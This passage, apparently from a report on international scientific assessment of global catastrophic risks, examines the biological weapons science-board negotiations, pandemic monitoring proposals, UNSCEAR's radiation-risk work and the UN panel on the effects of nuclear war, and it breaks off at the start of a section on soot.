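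The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Any deal would need approval at the next review conference, in 2027. The chair has warned that if that conference only starts a further process, some measures might have to wait until the 2032 conference.

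Much of the difficulty comes from issues largely unrelated to scientific advice. Delegates are negotiating the science mechanism alongside one that would help countries develop biology for peaceful purposes, and they have tried to make the two texts mirror each other. The same report must also address export restrictions, economic sanctions and verification. A dispute over any of these could block the science board, even though nearly everyone wants it.

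A single-hazard body is therefore not always easier to create than a broad one. A treaty gives its science board a ready audience, but where the members decide by consensus, any one of them can block the board's creation. This board would also advise only on science relevant to the weapons ban, so someone else would still have to compare an engineered pandemic with a natural one, or either with nuclear war.

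### What governments have agreed to elsewhere

Governments have recently been fairly willing to create panels on single subjects. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly began setting up a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, and in June 2025 countries agreed to establish it. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, about a year after Pouget and colleagues held their workshop.

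Efforts to create a panel on drug-resistant infections took longer. Carlson and colleagues trace calls for an IPCC-like body back more than a decade. In 2024 a UN declaration invited four international agencies to set up an independent panel in 2025. By mid-2025 the agencies aimed to launch it before the end of the year, but they had not decided whether governments would run it or how many scientists it would involve.

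The terms governments set for a panel matter as much as the number of panels. For chemicals, the Environment Assembly asked for evidence that is relevant to policy "without being policy prescriptive", and it wanted member governments to approve the programme of work. Bressler and Alstott's panel would recommend policies on every global catastrophic risk, which is much more than governments accepted for chemicals. The biological weapons draft allows recommendations, but only from a small committee and on themes that the treaty's members have chosen. Governments may accept advice more readily when they closely control its subject.

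How a panel is created probably matters too. The General Assembly can set one up by majority vote, as it did for the panel on nuclear war. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention can't do this under their current rules, so a single member can veto a panel. A cross-hazard panel created by the General Assembly would avoid that kind of veto, but a government that had voted against it might feel free to ignore its reports.

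### From reports to decisions

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response puts more weight on what happens after a report comes out. The WHO's Director-General set it up in 2020 to review the response to COVID-19, and its co-chairs are Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The Independent Panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026), a policy brief from May, distinguishes monitoring, which means collecting and analysing information, from accountability, which means holding someone responsible for acting on it. The Independent Panel thinks the world has many monitoring schemes but very little accountability, and it proposes six shifts:

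- National, regional and global bodies should have separate jobs. Neighbouring countries would review each other's preparations, because leaders may take criticism from neighbours more seriously than criticism from a global body.
- Everyone involved should agree on what monitoring is for and who will use it.
- Monitors should collect the smallest set of measurements that gives useful information, and people should be able to trace how each finding affected spending.
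- Countries should test whether their plans work in practice. One existing test is the 7-1-7 target, under which a country detects an outbreak within seven days, reports it within one day and responds effectively within another seven.
- Some institution should produce an authoritative assessment of pandemic risk.
- Governments and international organizations should answer for results instead of for following procedures. Countries that are open about their weaknesses should get something back, such as funding or technical help.

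The Independent Panel calls this a "federated" system, meaning one that divides work between levels of government, not between bodies for different hazards.

The third shift has the clearest practical example. The Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness projects, has a new metric that combines data on a country's hazards, vulnerabilities and capacity to respond. The fund uses it to direct money towards countries with high risk and high need. The metric is weaker than a trigger, because no score obliges the fund to pay, but it does allow a finding to influence a specific funding decision.

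The evidence for the wider argument is thin. The Independent Panel relied on documents, its own analysis and interviews with more than fifteen unnamed policymakers, academics and practitioners. One expert in field operations said that countries very rarely have a way to turn a monitoring result into a quick fix or a budget change. People who do this work are well placed to notice such a gap. But the brief does not compare countries that linked monitoring to funding with countries that didn't, so it can't show how much the link improves preparedness.

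The brief also supports the case for a new assessment body. The Independent Panel calls the lack of a single authoritative account of pandemic risk one of the most glaring gaps in the system. The Panel agrees with Carlson and colleagues that such an assessment is needed, but would start with a small coalition of willing countries, whose work formal institutions could adopt later. It doubts that better information would achieve much without the other five shifts.

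The Independent Panel wanted leaders at a UN meeting in September 2026 to start a time-limited process to design a common monitoring framework. It also called for a temporary successor to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which is due to close in late 2026. The General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics. According to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*, leaders welcomed the Pandemic Agreement in the declaration and called for negotiations to be concluded on its unfinished annex, which covers access to pathogens and the benefits of research on them.

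### Does better knowledge lead to better policy?

In CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), Guthrie raises a more basic doubt about how advice works. He criticizes what he calls a linear view, in which officials ask a question, experts answer it and officials act on the answer. He argues that the wording of the question can shape the advice. Experts may also know something important that officials never thought to ask about, and the process can fail if they can't communicate it. He worries that delegates who have never worked with scientific advice will settle the reporting rules too early and get less useful reports.

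These are one observer's reflections, but they fit Cash and colleagues' argument about relevance. Both suggest that a formal duty to respond has limits, since a government can reply on time to a report on the wrong question. Neither implies that assessments are useless.

### Four questions that divide the views

The choice among a standalone panel, a federation, new single-hazard bodies and better follow-through depends largely on four questions about existing bodies.

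1. **Do they examine extreme outcomes?** If they do, a federation could collect much of what governments need. If they don't, the case for a new panel is stronger, but its designers would have to explain why it would behave differently.
2. **Does a formal link to decisions give findings effect?** Carlson and colleagues expect governments to act on reports they helped to produce, while the Independent Panel wants ties to funding and peer review. If a treaty's schedule or a trigger matters more than either, then who writes the report is a secondary issue.
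3. **Do warnings change preparation?** A credible warning that governments ignored would count against spending more on assessment alone. It would count for less if they had no practical way to act on it in time.
4. **Can separate bodies write together?** A federation can't work otherwise. Filling gaps one hazard at a time also depends on it, because somebody has to study how the hazards interact. A standalone panel could bring the authors together itself, which is one of its main attractions if the existing bodies can't cooperate.

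## UNSCEAR and the assessment of radiation risk

UNSCEAR began as a response to fear of nuclear tests. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, and radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, about 80 nautical miles away. Several of the crew needed hospital treatment and one died. A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. By then, fallout was reaching people through air, water and food, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016). In December 1955 the General Assembly set up UNSCEAR, a committee of 15 countries including the United States and the Soviet Union, to assess the danger.

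Official histories credit the committee with helping to end the nuclear tests that spread fallout. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) article *UNSCEAR*, the committee's 1958 and 1962 reports provided the scientific basis for the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. UNEP credits only the first report. Neither organization is neutral, since UNEP houses the committee's staff and the IAEA uses its findings. At least one historian has argued that the committee instead served to delay the ban activists wanted. Both accounts could be right, because a study might have helped governments delay a ban in 1955 and still given them useful evidence by 1962.

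The treaty's contents fit the official version fairly well, since it banned the tests that spread the most fallout and allowed underground ones. But governments had other reasons to want a treaty in that form, since they disagreed about how to detect underground tests and signed less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The committee probably helped by giving both sides of the Cold War a shared account of fallout, but no one knows whether the treaty would have come later without it.

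The dose from fallout peaked in 1963, the year of the treaty. Holm (2000), in *UNSCEAR*, an overview he wrote as the committee's chairman, puts that year's world average at 0.15 millisieverts (mSv), about 7 per cent of the annual dose from natural sources. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how much biological harm each type of radiation does, and a millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert.

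In 1973 the General Assembly asked the committee to consider the risks of radiation from all sources. Most of the committee's recent work concerns medicine, workplaces, nuclear power and natural radiation.

### How the committee writes a report

The committee's evaluation of second cancers illustrates its method. Radiotherapy for a tumour also exposes some healthy tissue to radiation, which can cause a new cancer years later. According to UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024), the committee approved a plan for the evaluation in 2019. It then assembled 37 experts from 17 countries, four of whom served as critical reviewers, and admitted observers from the IAEA, the WHO and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a body of specialists that recommends dose limits.

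The experts searched the literature and pooled the results for seven types of tissue, including the breast, lungs and thyroid. The committee has written criteria to help it decide which studies of exposed populations are good enough to use. The experts revised the draft substantially after receiving numerous comments. The committee approved the text in May 2024 at a meeting in Vienna attended by about 180 experts from 30 member countries and 10 international organizations (UN Information Service, 2024).

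UNSCEAR found that 5 to 15 per cent of cancer survivors may develop a second cancer, but that radiotherapy probably causes only a small share of these. The risk per unit of dose was generally lower than in studies of other exposed groups, such as atomic bomb survivors. The committee added that fear of a second cancer alone should not deter patients from radiotherapy. This is close to a recommendation, although the committee's job is to assess evidence.

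The General Assembly received a summary in July 2024. The Assembly had asked for full reports within a year of approval, but the first volume of the 2024 report came out only in December 2025, according to the record for UNSCEAR's *Deliberations of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2025). That was more than six years after the committee approved the plan for the evaluation, making UNSCEAR about as slow as the IPCC.

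National delegations of scientists approve UNSCEAR's reports, without the line-by-line negotiation among diplomats that an IPCC summary goes through. Governments discuss the reports afterwards in New York. In October 2025, for instance, the Holy See (2025) praised the committee's work and called the effects of atomic radiation a matter of profound concern. The General Assembly passes a resolution on the subject every year, but no government has to act on the findings.

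UNSCEAR's sessions are private. It listed the June 2025 session as a closed meeting with registration by invitation. Privacy may make it easier for scientists to disagree with their government's position, but outsiders cannot see who objected to what.

### From bomb survivors to dose limits

The committee's influence is easiest to trace in radiation-protection agencies' common assumption that a dose of one sievert, received slowly or in small amounts, gives a person a 5 per cent chance of dying from a cancer caused by the radiation. Holm explains where the figure comes from.

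UNSCEAR's main source is the Life Span Study, which follows survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Among about 86,500 people, some 7,800 died of cancer between 1950 and 1990, and researchers attributed about 5 per cent of those deaths to radiation. The worldwide system of radiation protection is therefore based largely on around 400 deaths, though studies of patients and workers give broadly similar results.

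The committee estimated from these data that a sudden dose of one sievert carries a 0.9 per cent lifetime risk of fatal leukaemia and an 11.2 per cent risk of other fatal cancers, or about 12 per cent in total. If the risk fades 40 years after exposure, the total is 9 to 10 per cent. In animals, the same dose generally causes fewer cancers when it is spread over time. ICRP therefore halved the committee's 1988 estimates, which gave a risk of 5 per cent. In 2000, after reviewing newer data, the committee concluded that 5 per cent still seemed valid.

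Dividing by two was a judgment, because the committee had recommended a factor below three without settling on one value. Without the reduction, the estimate would be about twice as high.

The figure also relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose however small the dose is. National Academies' *Analysis of Cancer Risks in Populations Near Nuclear Facilities* (2012) notes that ICRP and two American expert groups have repeatedly reviewed and endorsed the model. A straight line fits the bomb-survivor data across the whole range of doses, but a curve fits better at doses below 2 grays. (A gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and for gamma rays one gray is equivalent to one sievert.)

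ICRP uses UNSCEAR's scientific findings to recommend a system of protection. The IAEA then issues international safety standards with the WHO, the International Labour Organization and others. Governments consider these standards when writing their laws and regulations. In Britain, for example, the Health Protection Agency endorsed ICRP's system and described UNSCEAR as the principal source of the science behind it.

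ICRP's 5 per cent figure is good evidence of UNSCEAR's influence, because it can be traced through a calculation to a particular UNSCEAR report. This influence did not require a trigger or legal duty. The organizations that write the rules wanted a common scientific basis and were used to taking it from UNSCEAR.

UNSCEAR also draws on ICRP. ICRP observers sit in on UNSCEAR's expert groups, and the committee expresses doses in units that ICRP helped define. The two bodies signed a cooperation agreement in May 2024. These close ties help findings reach the people who set standards, but they also make agreement between UNSCEAR and ICRP weak evidence that either is right.

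### Attributing harm and inferring risk

In 2007 the General Assembly asked UNSCEAR to clarify when an illness can be attributed to radiation. The committee finished its answer in 2012 and published it as *Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation* (2015). Its central distinction is between attribution (establishing that radiation caused past harm) and inference (estimating the harm a future exposure might cause).

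Doctors can sometimes attribute harm in one person to radiation. A very high dose, of roughly one gray or more, kills enough cells to damage tissue visibly, and a doctor who has ruled out other causes can be sure that radiation was responsible. Doctors generally cannot say that radiation caused a patient's cancer, because a tumour caused by radiation looks like any other and no known biological marker distinguishes it. They can still say that radiation made the cancer more likely.

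For cancer, researchers therefore have to look for extra cases across a whole population. *UN approves radiation advice*, from the nuclear industry's news service World Nuclear News, lists the committee's conditions for doing so at doses below 100 mSv. The disease must be rare without radiation and very sensitive to it, and there must be enough cases to rule out chance. Childhood thyroid cancer after the 1986 Chernobyl accident meets these conditions, because it is normally rare and children's thyroids absorb radioactive iodine.

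Most cancers are too common for this to work at low doses. UNSCEAR estimated in its annual report to the General Assembly, *联合国原子辐射影响问题科学委员会的报告* (2025), that a dose of 0.1 gray would cause 30 to 80 extra deaths from solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood) per 10,000 people. Without that dose, 700 to 1,700 of the 10,000 would still die of solid cancers.

A rough calculation shows how many people a study would need to detect such an effect. Suppose that 12 per cent of people normally die of solid cancers, and that 0.1 gray raises this by half a percentage point. Researchers compare N exposed people with N unexposed people:

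- The radiation adds about 0.005 × N deaths.
- Chance alone makes the two groups differ by about 0.46 × √N deaths (one standard deviation).
- For the excess to be twice as large as this, N must be about 34,000.

The study would therefore need 34,000 people in each group, and researchers would have to follow all of them until they died. A tenth of the dose would produce a tenth of the excess, but the study would need a hundred times as many people, or 3.4 million per group. In practice it would need even more, because exposed and unexposed people also differ in how much they smoke, what they eat and how often they see a doctor.

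Inference does not have to pass this test. Someone planning a nuclear plant or a scanning programme must make an assumption about the risk from small doses before anybody has received them, and it is prudent to assume there is some. The 5 per cent figure can therefore be a reasonable basis for a safety rule even if it is a poor way to work out how many people an accident killed.

### Small doses to billions of people

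The difference becomes important when a small dose reaches a very large population. Imagine an accident that gives everyone on Earth 10 microsieverts. UNSCEAR estimates that people receive 3.0 mSv a year from natural sources on average, so 10 microsieverts is about 29 hours' worth. Multiplying the dose by the number of people gives the collective dose, which specialists measure in person-sieverts:

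8,000,000,000 people × 0.00001 sieverts = 80,000 person-sieverts

80,000 person-sieverts × 5 per cent per sievert = 4,000 deaths

The committee "does not recommend multiplying low doses by large numbers of individuals" when the added dose is no higher than natural background levels, as quoted by World Nuclear News. The risk per sievert is too uncertain at such doses. In this example, the calculation extends a straight line down to a dose 10,000 times smaller than 100 mSv, the level around which direct evidence of harm becomes hard to find. No study could check the answer, because by the same reasoning as before, it would need more than three trillion people in each group.

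The method also gives odd results when applied to natural radiation, where it implies 1.2 million deaths a year. In 2024 the committee raised its estimate of the average natural dose from 2.4 to 3.0 mSv, mostly because it had better methods and data from more places. That revision alone would account for 240,000 of those deaths, or 60 times the toll of the imaginary accident, even though people's actual exposure may not have changed.

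The sum still has meaning. If risk is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, 4,000 is the expected number of deaths, and it makes no moral difference that nobody could identify the victims. The committee's advice does not imply that the true number is zero. A regulator comparing two reactor designs could sensibly use collective dose, since an error in the 5 per cent figure would affect both designs alike. The figure covers only cancer, but in 2025 the committee also reported signs that radiation raises the risk of heart disease and stroke. It found no evidence of a safe threshold in the workers and other groups it examined, although the studies disagreed too much for it to estimate lifetime risks.

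The advice covers only low doses, so it would matter less for a global catastrophe. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, the average person would have to receive about 2 sieverts, or some 670 years' worth of natural radiation, for radiation to kill 10 per cent of humanity through cancer. A smaller dose would be enough if people received it all at once. But if a cross-hazard panel asked each assessment body for expected deaths, UNSCEAR might not provide a number for an accident that spread a little radiation around the world.

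### What it found at Fukushima

In 2012 UNSCEAR presented the General Assembly with preliminary findings on the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which an earthquake and tsunami had caused in March 2011. World Nuclear News reported that the committee had observed no health effects from radiation among the public, workers or children in the area. About 170 workers had received more than 100 mSv, and six had received more than 250 mSv. Six workers had died since the accident, but the committee concluded that radiation had not contributed to their deaths. Discussing radioactive iodine, it put the largest dose to a Japanese child at 35 mSv, which it called reassuring compared with Chernobyl.

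At 100 mSv each, the 5 per cent figure implies roughly one extra cancer death among the 170 workers. On the committee's 2025 figures for the general population, between 12 and 29 of them would die of solid cancers anyway. Researchers could not detect one more death against that background, so they would expect to observe no effect whether or not it occurs. The findings also came too early to provide much evidence about cancer, which usually takes years to develop.

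The doses were low partly because Japanese authorities evacuated children before the radiation was released, gave out iodine pills and kept contaminated food and water off the market. The findings therefore describe an accident in a rich country with a working government. They are a poor guide to the worst cases, such as a meltdown during a war or after the emergency services had collapsed.

The committee has since published detailed reports on the accident, and contamination has continued to fall. According to 24.KG's *Природный радиационный фон — главный источник облучения населения в мире*, people in nearby towns that were never evacuated now receive at most about 0.3 mSv a year from the accident, a tenth of the average natural dose.

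### Critics on both sides

Some critics think official bodies badly understate the danger of radiation. CounterPunch's *Scientist’s Warnings Against Radiation* (2026) reviews a book by Cindy Folkers and Ian Fairlie about 39 scientists who warned of the danger and, they say, were mistreated for it by universities, government and industry. Folkers and Fairlie argue that official estimates neglect heart disease, radiation inside the body and the greater vulnerability of women and children.

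Some of this criticism does not apply to the committee's recent work. Its 2025 cancer evaluation found that the risk of cancer from radiation is generally higher for women than for men and higher for people exposed as children. At the same session, the committee approved a separate evaluation of heart disease and stroke. The critics could still be right that dose limits protect women and children too little, but that criticism would apply to the organizations that set the limits.

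Their strongest evidence is a 2008 German government study known as KiKK. It found 120 per cent more leukaemia than expected, and 60 per cent more cancer overall, among children under five who lived within 5 kilometres of a nuclear plant. An expert group appointed by Germany's radiation-protection agency confirmed the link with distance. But the researchers had neither measured nor modelled radiation, so the study could not show what caused the cancers. Officials usually reply that the doses are too small to explain the increase. UNSCEAR estimates that people near nuclear plants generally receive no more than a few tens of microsieverts a year.

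That reply depends on the risk estimates that the critics dispute. It would fail if unborn children were far more sensitive to radiation than the estimates assume, as Folkers and Fairlie suggest. But natural radiation gives the same children a dose perhaps a hundred times larger, so such sensitivity should also produce large differences in leukaemia rates between places with high and low natural radiation.

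Fairlie also objects to the bomb-survivor data. In an article reposted as nuclear-news' *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026), he points out that the survivors received their dose in less than a second, while most people receive theirs slowly. The study also began five years after the bombings, by which time many people had died without entering the records. These are real weaknesses. The best reply is in the committee's 2025 evaluation, which compared estimates from the survivors with estimates from patients, workers and people exposed through the environment, and found that they largely agreed for the situations it examined.

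The disagreement over nuclear tests is far larger. Newsbeast's *4 εκατομμύρια πρόωροι θάνατοι οφείλονται στις πυρηνικές δοκιμές* covers a report by the charity Norwegian People's Aid, which links the tests to more than four million premature deaths. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, four million deaths would require a collective dose of 80 million person-sieverts. That is 16 mSv for each of five billion people, or about a hundred times the world average in the peak year of 1963. Doses add up over decades, but annual doses fell quickly once testing moved underground. The charity's figure is therefore probably based on a higher risk per unit of dose, and Tilman Ruff, a co-author of the report, says the risks are much greater than experts had believed.

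Other critics think official bodies exaggerate the risk. Shanahan (2026), in *Our Monumental Challenge*, reposts a *Health Physics* paper that calls low-level radiation perfectly safe. The paper attributes public fear to ICRP and its no-threshold assumption, and argues that this fear did more damage at Fukushima than radiation did. The concern about fear is reasonable, and the IAEA's *Radiation and Health Effects and Inferring Radiation Risks* also observes that anxiety about radiation is often out of proportion to the likely harm. But the committee's 2025 evaluation counts against the claim of perfect safety. It found stronger evidence than before of extra cancers at doses below 0.1 gray, at least for some types of cancer and in some of the groups studied.

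### Independence, staff and money

UNSCEAR now has 31 member countries, whose governments choose the delegates. Several of these governments run nuclear plants or own nuclear weapons. Governments also supply much of the data. For its latest evaluation of public exposure, the committee combined figures from 61 countries, a minority of the UN's members, with published research and data from international organizations. A government with an embarrassing contaminated site could choose not to send any data.

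UNSCEAR's members include countries that agree on very little else, such as Iran and the United States, or Russia and Ukraine. This makes it hard for one government to dictate a finding, but it offers less protection against an interest that many members share, such as the future of nuclear power.

The committee's most open dispute over its independence has been with UNEP, which has provided its secretariat since 1976. In May 2025 the secretariat had four staff, one of them on long-term sick leave, and a UN hiring freeze had left two essential posts empty. UNEP planned to bring in a temporary secretary at a senior grade just before the annual session. The committee's officers objected that, as they understood it, the candidate had no background in radiation science, and that the money should be spent on filling the empty posts. Delegates from 14 countries, including China, France, Iran and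 Ukraine, backed them. UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, replied that the appointment would cost nothing extra and would give the secretariat the leadership it lacked.

At the June session, UNEP's deputy head announced that the committee would come under UNEP's chief scientist from August and that closer ties with UNEP's programme could raise its profile. The committee protested that UNEP's role was to provide administrative support, not to bring the committee into its programme. It asked the General Assembly to have the Secretary-General review whether UNEP should remain its host.

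A shortage of money is a more ordinary problem, but it slows the committee's work more. The committee depends mainly on the regular UN budget. In 2024 it received only 60 per cent of its approved allocation for non-staff costs, and in 2025 the Secretary-General capped UN spending at about 80 per cent of approved budgets. Seventeen governments paid for their own delegates to attend the 2025 session. Three evaluations due to begin between 2020 and 2024 had not started by May 2024 because the secretariat could not support them.

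The committee still approved its evaluations of cancer and circulatory disease in 2025. It planned to start only one more evaluation that year, on the eye, and gave the experts working on the nervous system two extra years. It planned a worldwide survey of medical exposure for 2026. It also planned to meet from 4 to 8 May 2026 and reconsider whether it could begin work on the immune system and on wildlife.

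UNSCEAR operates with fewer paid staff than Bressler and Alstott want for a single working group of their panel. Its experience suggests that paid staff can be scarcer than volunteer experts. Member countries offered more experts in 2025, but the committee first needed to know whether it would have the staff to organize them.

### Does it study the worst cases?

The committee's mandate seems broad enough to include extreme outcomes. It covers the risks of radiation from all sources, and the General Assembly's 1973 request does not limit it to past events.

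In practice, the committee studies exposures that have occurred or that occur routinely. None of the evaluations listed as completed, begun or planned in its 2024 and 2025 reports concerns a nuclear war, an attack on a reactor or an accident worse than Chernobyl. Its assessments of the legacy of weapons tests, in places such as Kazakhstan and the Marshall Islands, cover doses to people who live there. The 2025 cancer evaluation contains four hypothetical scenarios, including a medical scan of a one-year-old and a working life around radiation, but the largest dose in any of them is 0.1 gray.

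This probably has more to do with method than timidity. The committee reviews published studies of people who received known doses of radiation. To assess a nuclear war, someone would first have to assume how many weapons explode and where, and a review of health studies cannot provide those assumptions.

The General Assembly has encouraged the committee to be ready for unplanned work on nuclear accidents, including accidents during military operations, which are a realistic concern with reactors in a war zone. This is a small step towards covering more dangerous situations, but the committee would still be assessing accidents after they happened. It has warned that its staffing problems threaten even this work.

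Governments assigned the study of the effects of nuclear war to a separate panel, which was consulting diplomats and scientists in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). That panel could take its estimates of cancer risk from UNSCEAR, but it would need other sources for the number of weapons, the spread of fallout and how many people could find shelter.

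## International assessments of nuclear war

Nuclear war is the clearest case of international bodies directly studying an extreme outcome. Several did so in the 1980s, and a UN panel is now doing so again, with better climate models and far fewer warheads to consider.

### Nuclear winter and the studies of the 1980s

In the early 1980s a small group of scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, modelled how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. According to Ross (2025), in the Arms Control Association article *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, they found that soot would rise high into the atmosphere and absorb sunlight, and the resulting heat would keep it there for years. Noon would look like twilight, and temperatures could drop below freezing in summer. The scientists called this nuclear winter. It implied that countries far from the fighting could lose their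 harvests.

International bodies produced several large assessments of nuclear war in the 1980s. The WHO reported on its health effects in 1984 and 1987. The international science unions ran an environmental study, SCOPE-ENUWAR, and a UN study of climatic and other global effects followed in 1988. Official assessors can correct an alarming claim without dismissing it. According to Ross, the large studies that American and international agencies funded at the time softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but still supported the main conclusion, that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling worldwide.

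Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the country that launched it, because the smoke would spread everywhere. His fiercest critics had military ties, particularly those at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The Livermore physicist Edward Teller called him a "propagandizer". Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but he thought the uncertainties were too large for anyone to know whether it would.

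It's hard to show that the studies changed policy. Khalilur Rahman, president of the General Assembly, said in September 2026 that the number of warheads had fallen from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to just over 12,000 (El Heraldo de Saltillo, *Arsenal nuclear mundial podría crecer por primera vez*, 2026). That decline began before the UN study came out, so the study can't have started it. Earlier research may have helped persuade leaders, but Ross attributes the lower risk of a large war to the end of the Cold War, the collapse of the Soviet Union and arms reduction treaties.

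Most researchers then left the subject alone for nearly two decades. The United Nations describes the 1988 study as its last of this kind. Nobody had a duty to update it, even as climate models improved and India and Pakistan built nuclear arsenals.

### The vote for a new panel

Interest revived as relations between nuclear-armed countries worsened. Ireland and New Zealand, as part of a coalition of 48 countries, introduced a resolution for a new study, according to the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security's *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations*. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024. UNA-UK, a charity that supports the UN, says 144 countries voted in favour, including China and eight NATO members.

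France, Russia and the UK voted against, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will writes in *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* that France and the UK reportedly tried, but failed, to persuade their NATO allies to join them in voting against.

The three opponents had an obvious interest in the study's outcome. Many countries without nuclear weapons support a treaty that bans them, and Ross writes that the prospect of worldwide climate disruption is an important part of their case. A UN finding that even a limited nuclear war would starve neutral countries would strengthen that case and make nuclear deterrence harder to defend. But this interest can't fully explain their votes, since China also relies on deterrence and voted for the study.

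### What the panel has to deliver

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) sets out the panel's terms of reference. The General Assembly asked for an account of the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later, at local, regional and planetary scale. The panel must cover climate, radiation, health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy, and identify where scientists agree and where they need to do more research. The General Assembly did not ask for policy recommendations or for the probability of a war.

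The panel's mandate is in some ways stronger than that of UNSCEAR or the IPCC. It can commission new studies, including modelling, as well as review published ones. Governments will consider the final report in 2027, but the resolution gives them no power to approve or edit the text. Funding is the weak point, because the resolution has no budget line for new studies and the General Assembly only encouraged voluntary contributions.

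The Secretary-General appointed the 21 members as individuals, from government nominations and a public call for candidates. They serve as volunteers. Cetto (2025), in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, described their first months of work to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Cetto, a Mexican physicist and former deputy head of the IAEA, chairs the panel, and Sir Andrew Haines, a British public-health researcher, is a vice-chair. At their first full meeting, in September 2025, the members split into three groups:

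- The first studies the physical effects of explosions, including blast, fire, radiation and changes in the climate.
- The second studies direct harm to people, ecosystems, farming and livestock.
- The third studies how that harm spreads through economies, governments and infrastructure.

Some members sit on more than one group, and a scientific secretary looks for gaps between the groups' work. This coordination matters because the second group can't estimate crop losses until the first has estimated the cooling, and the third needs both estimates. The chapters would also be inconsistent if the groups assumed different wars.

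The panel planned its first round of expert consultations for December 2025. Human Rights Now reported that participants at a further consultation in New York in April 2026 asked for regular contact with outside experts and for affected communities to be included. UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026), a timetable from the UN disarmament office, listed sessions in Geneva from 14 to 18 September 2026. Others are already preparing to use the panel's results. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from an international organization of scientists, appeared in November and is meant to connect the updated science with policy.

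The panel is also a small test of cooperation between existing bodies. The General Assembly called on ten organizations, including UNSCEAR, the WHO, the World Meteorological Organization and the World Food Programme, to contribute expertise, studies and data, but none of them is required to. The atmospheric chemist Laura Revell belongs to both this panel and the UN Environment Programme's panel on the effects of ozone loss, according to the University of Canterbury's *UC scientist to serve on United Nations panel*.

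Opponents of the panel will probably question its impartiality, and they can cite some evidence. The resolution that requires the panel to be objective also declares that eliminating nuclear weapons is the best guarantee against nuclear war. The Japan Times reported that another deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, hoped to influence nuclear-armed states by showing that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". He said this about two years before the panel's report was due. His experience is a good reason to have him on the panel, but his prediction goes well beyond what the published science supports.

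### From weapons to famine

A study of this kind follows a chain of causes, and scientists have to make a separate estimate at each link. The most thorough recent account is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered. The committee that wrote it did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout, but it reviewed the research on every other step:

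1. **Weapons.** Modellers choose how many warheads explode, how powerful they are and where they land. The committee proposed four scenarios: 2,000 warheads in a war between major powers, 400 in a more moderate exchange, 150 between regional powers, and a single detonation.
2. **Fires.** Each explosion gives off a flash of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast then damages buildings and starts more fires, though it can also blow out flames. Where there is enough to burn, separate fires may merge into a firestorm with a powerful updraught.
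3. **Soot.** The fires produce black carbon, which absorbs sunlight. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove the particles within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, they can last for years.
4. **Cooling.** Less sunlight reaches the ground. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, but the oceans could stay colder for decades. Rainfall changes within about two weeks. Damage to the ozone layer also lets in more ultraviolet light.
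5. **Crops.** Harvests shrink because of the cold and the changes in rainfall. Ross mentions a study in which a war between India and Pakistan significantly reduced rice growing in China for a decade.
6. **Famine.** The number of people who starve depends on food stocks, trade and how governments behave. Hoarding or a collapse in shipping could turn a poor harvest into a famine.

Famine would probably cause most of the deaths in a large nuclear war. Brian Toon, who helped introduce the idea of nuclear winter, gives rough proportions in the abstract for a lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout would. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, which approaches the world's population.

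The Ukrainian magazine Focus repeats a widely quoted estimate that up to five billion people (more than 60 per cent of humanity) would starve after a full-scale nuclear war. The figure almost certainly comes from Xia and colleagues (2022), who modelled how crops, livestock and fisheries would respond to different amounts of soot.

The famine estimate also affects whether nuclear war counts as a global catastrophe. The explosions alone might not reach the 10 per cent threshold, which is about 800 million deaths. A war would then qualify only because of deaths from famine, which scientists are much less certain about.

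The National Academies committee thinks scientists can simulate the climate fairly well once they know how much soot is in the stratosphere. They know much less about how countries would use their weapons, how modern cities burn, how ecosystems respond to sudden cold and how societies react. Most research on climate and ecosystems concerns gradual warming, and modellers can't simply reverse its findings to predict the effects of an abrupt freeze. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* describes how even a limited exchange might raise food prices, disable water and power systems and overwhelm governments far from the blasts. These effects are plausible, but nobody has a tested model of them.

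### The dispute over soot

Scientists largely agree that if a great deal of soot reached the stratosphere, the planet would cool substantially. They disagree about how much would get there. A simplified version of the calculation shows why:

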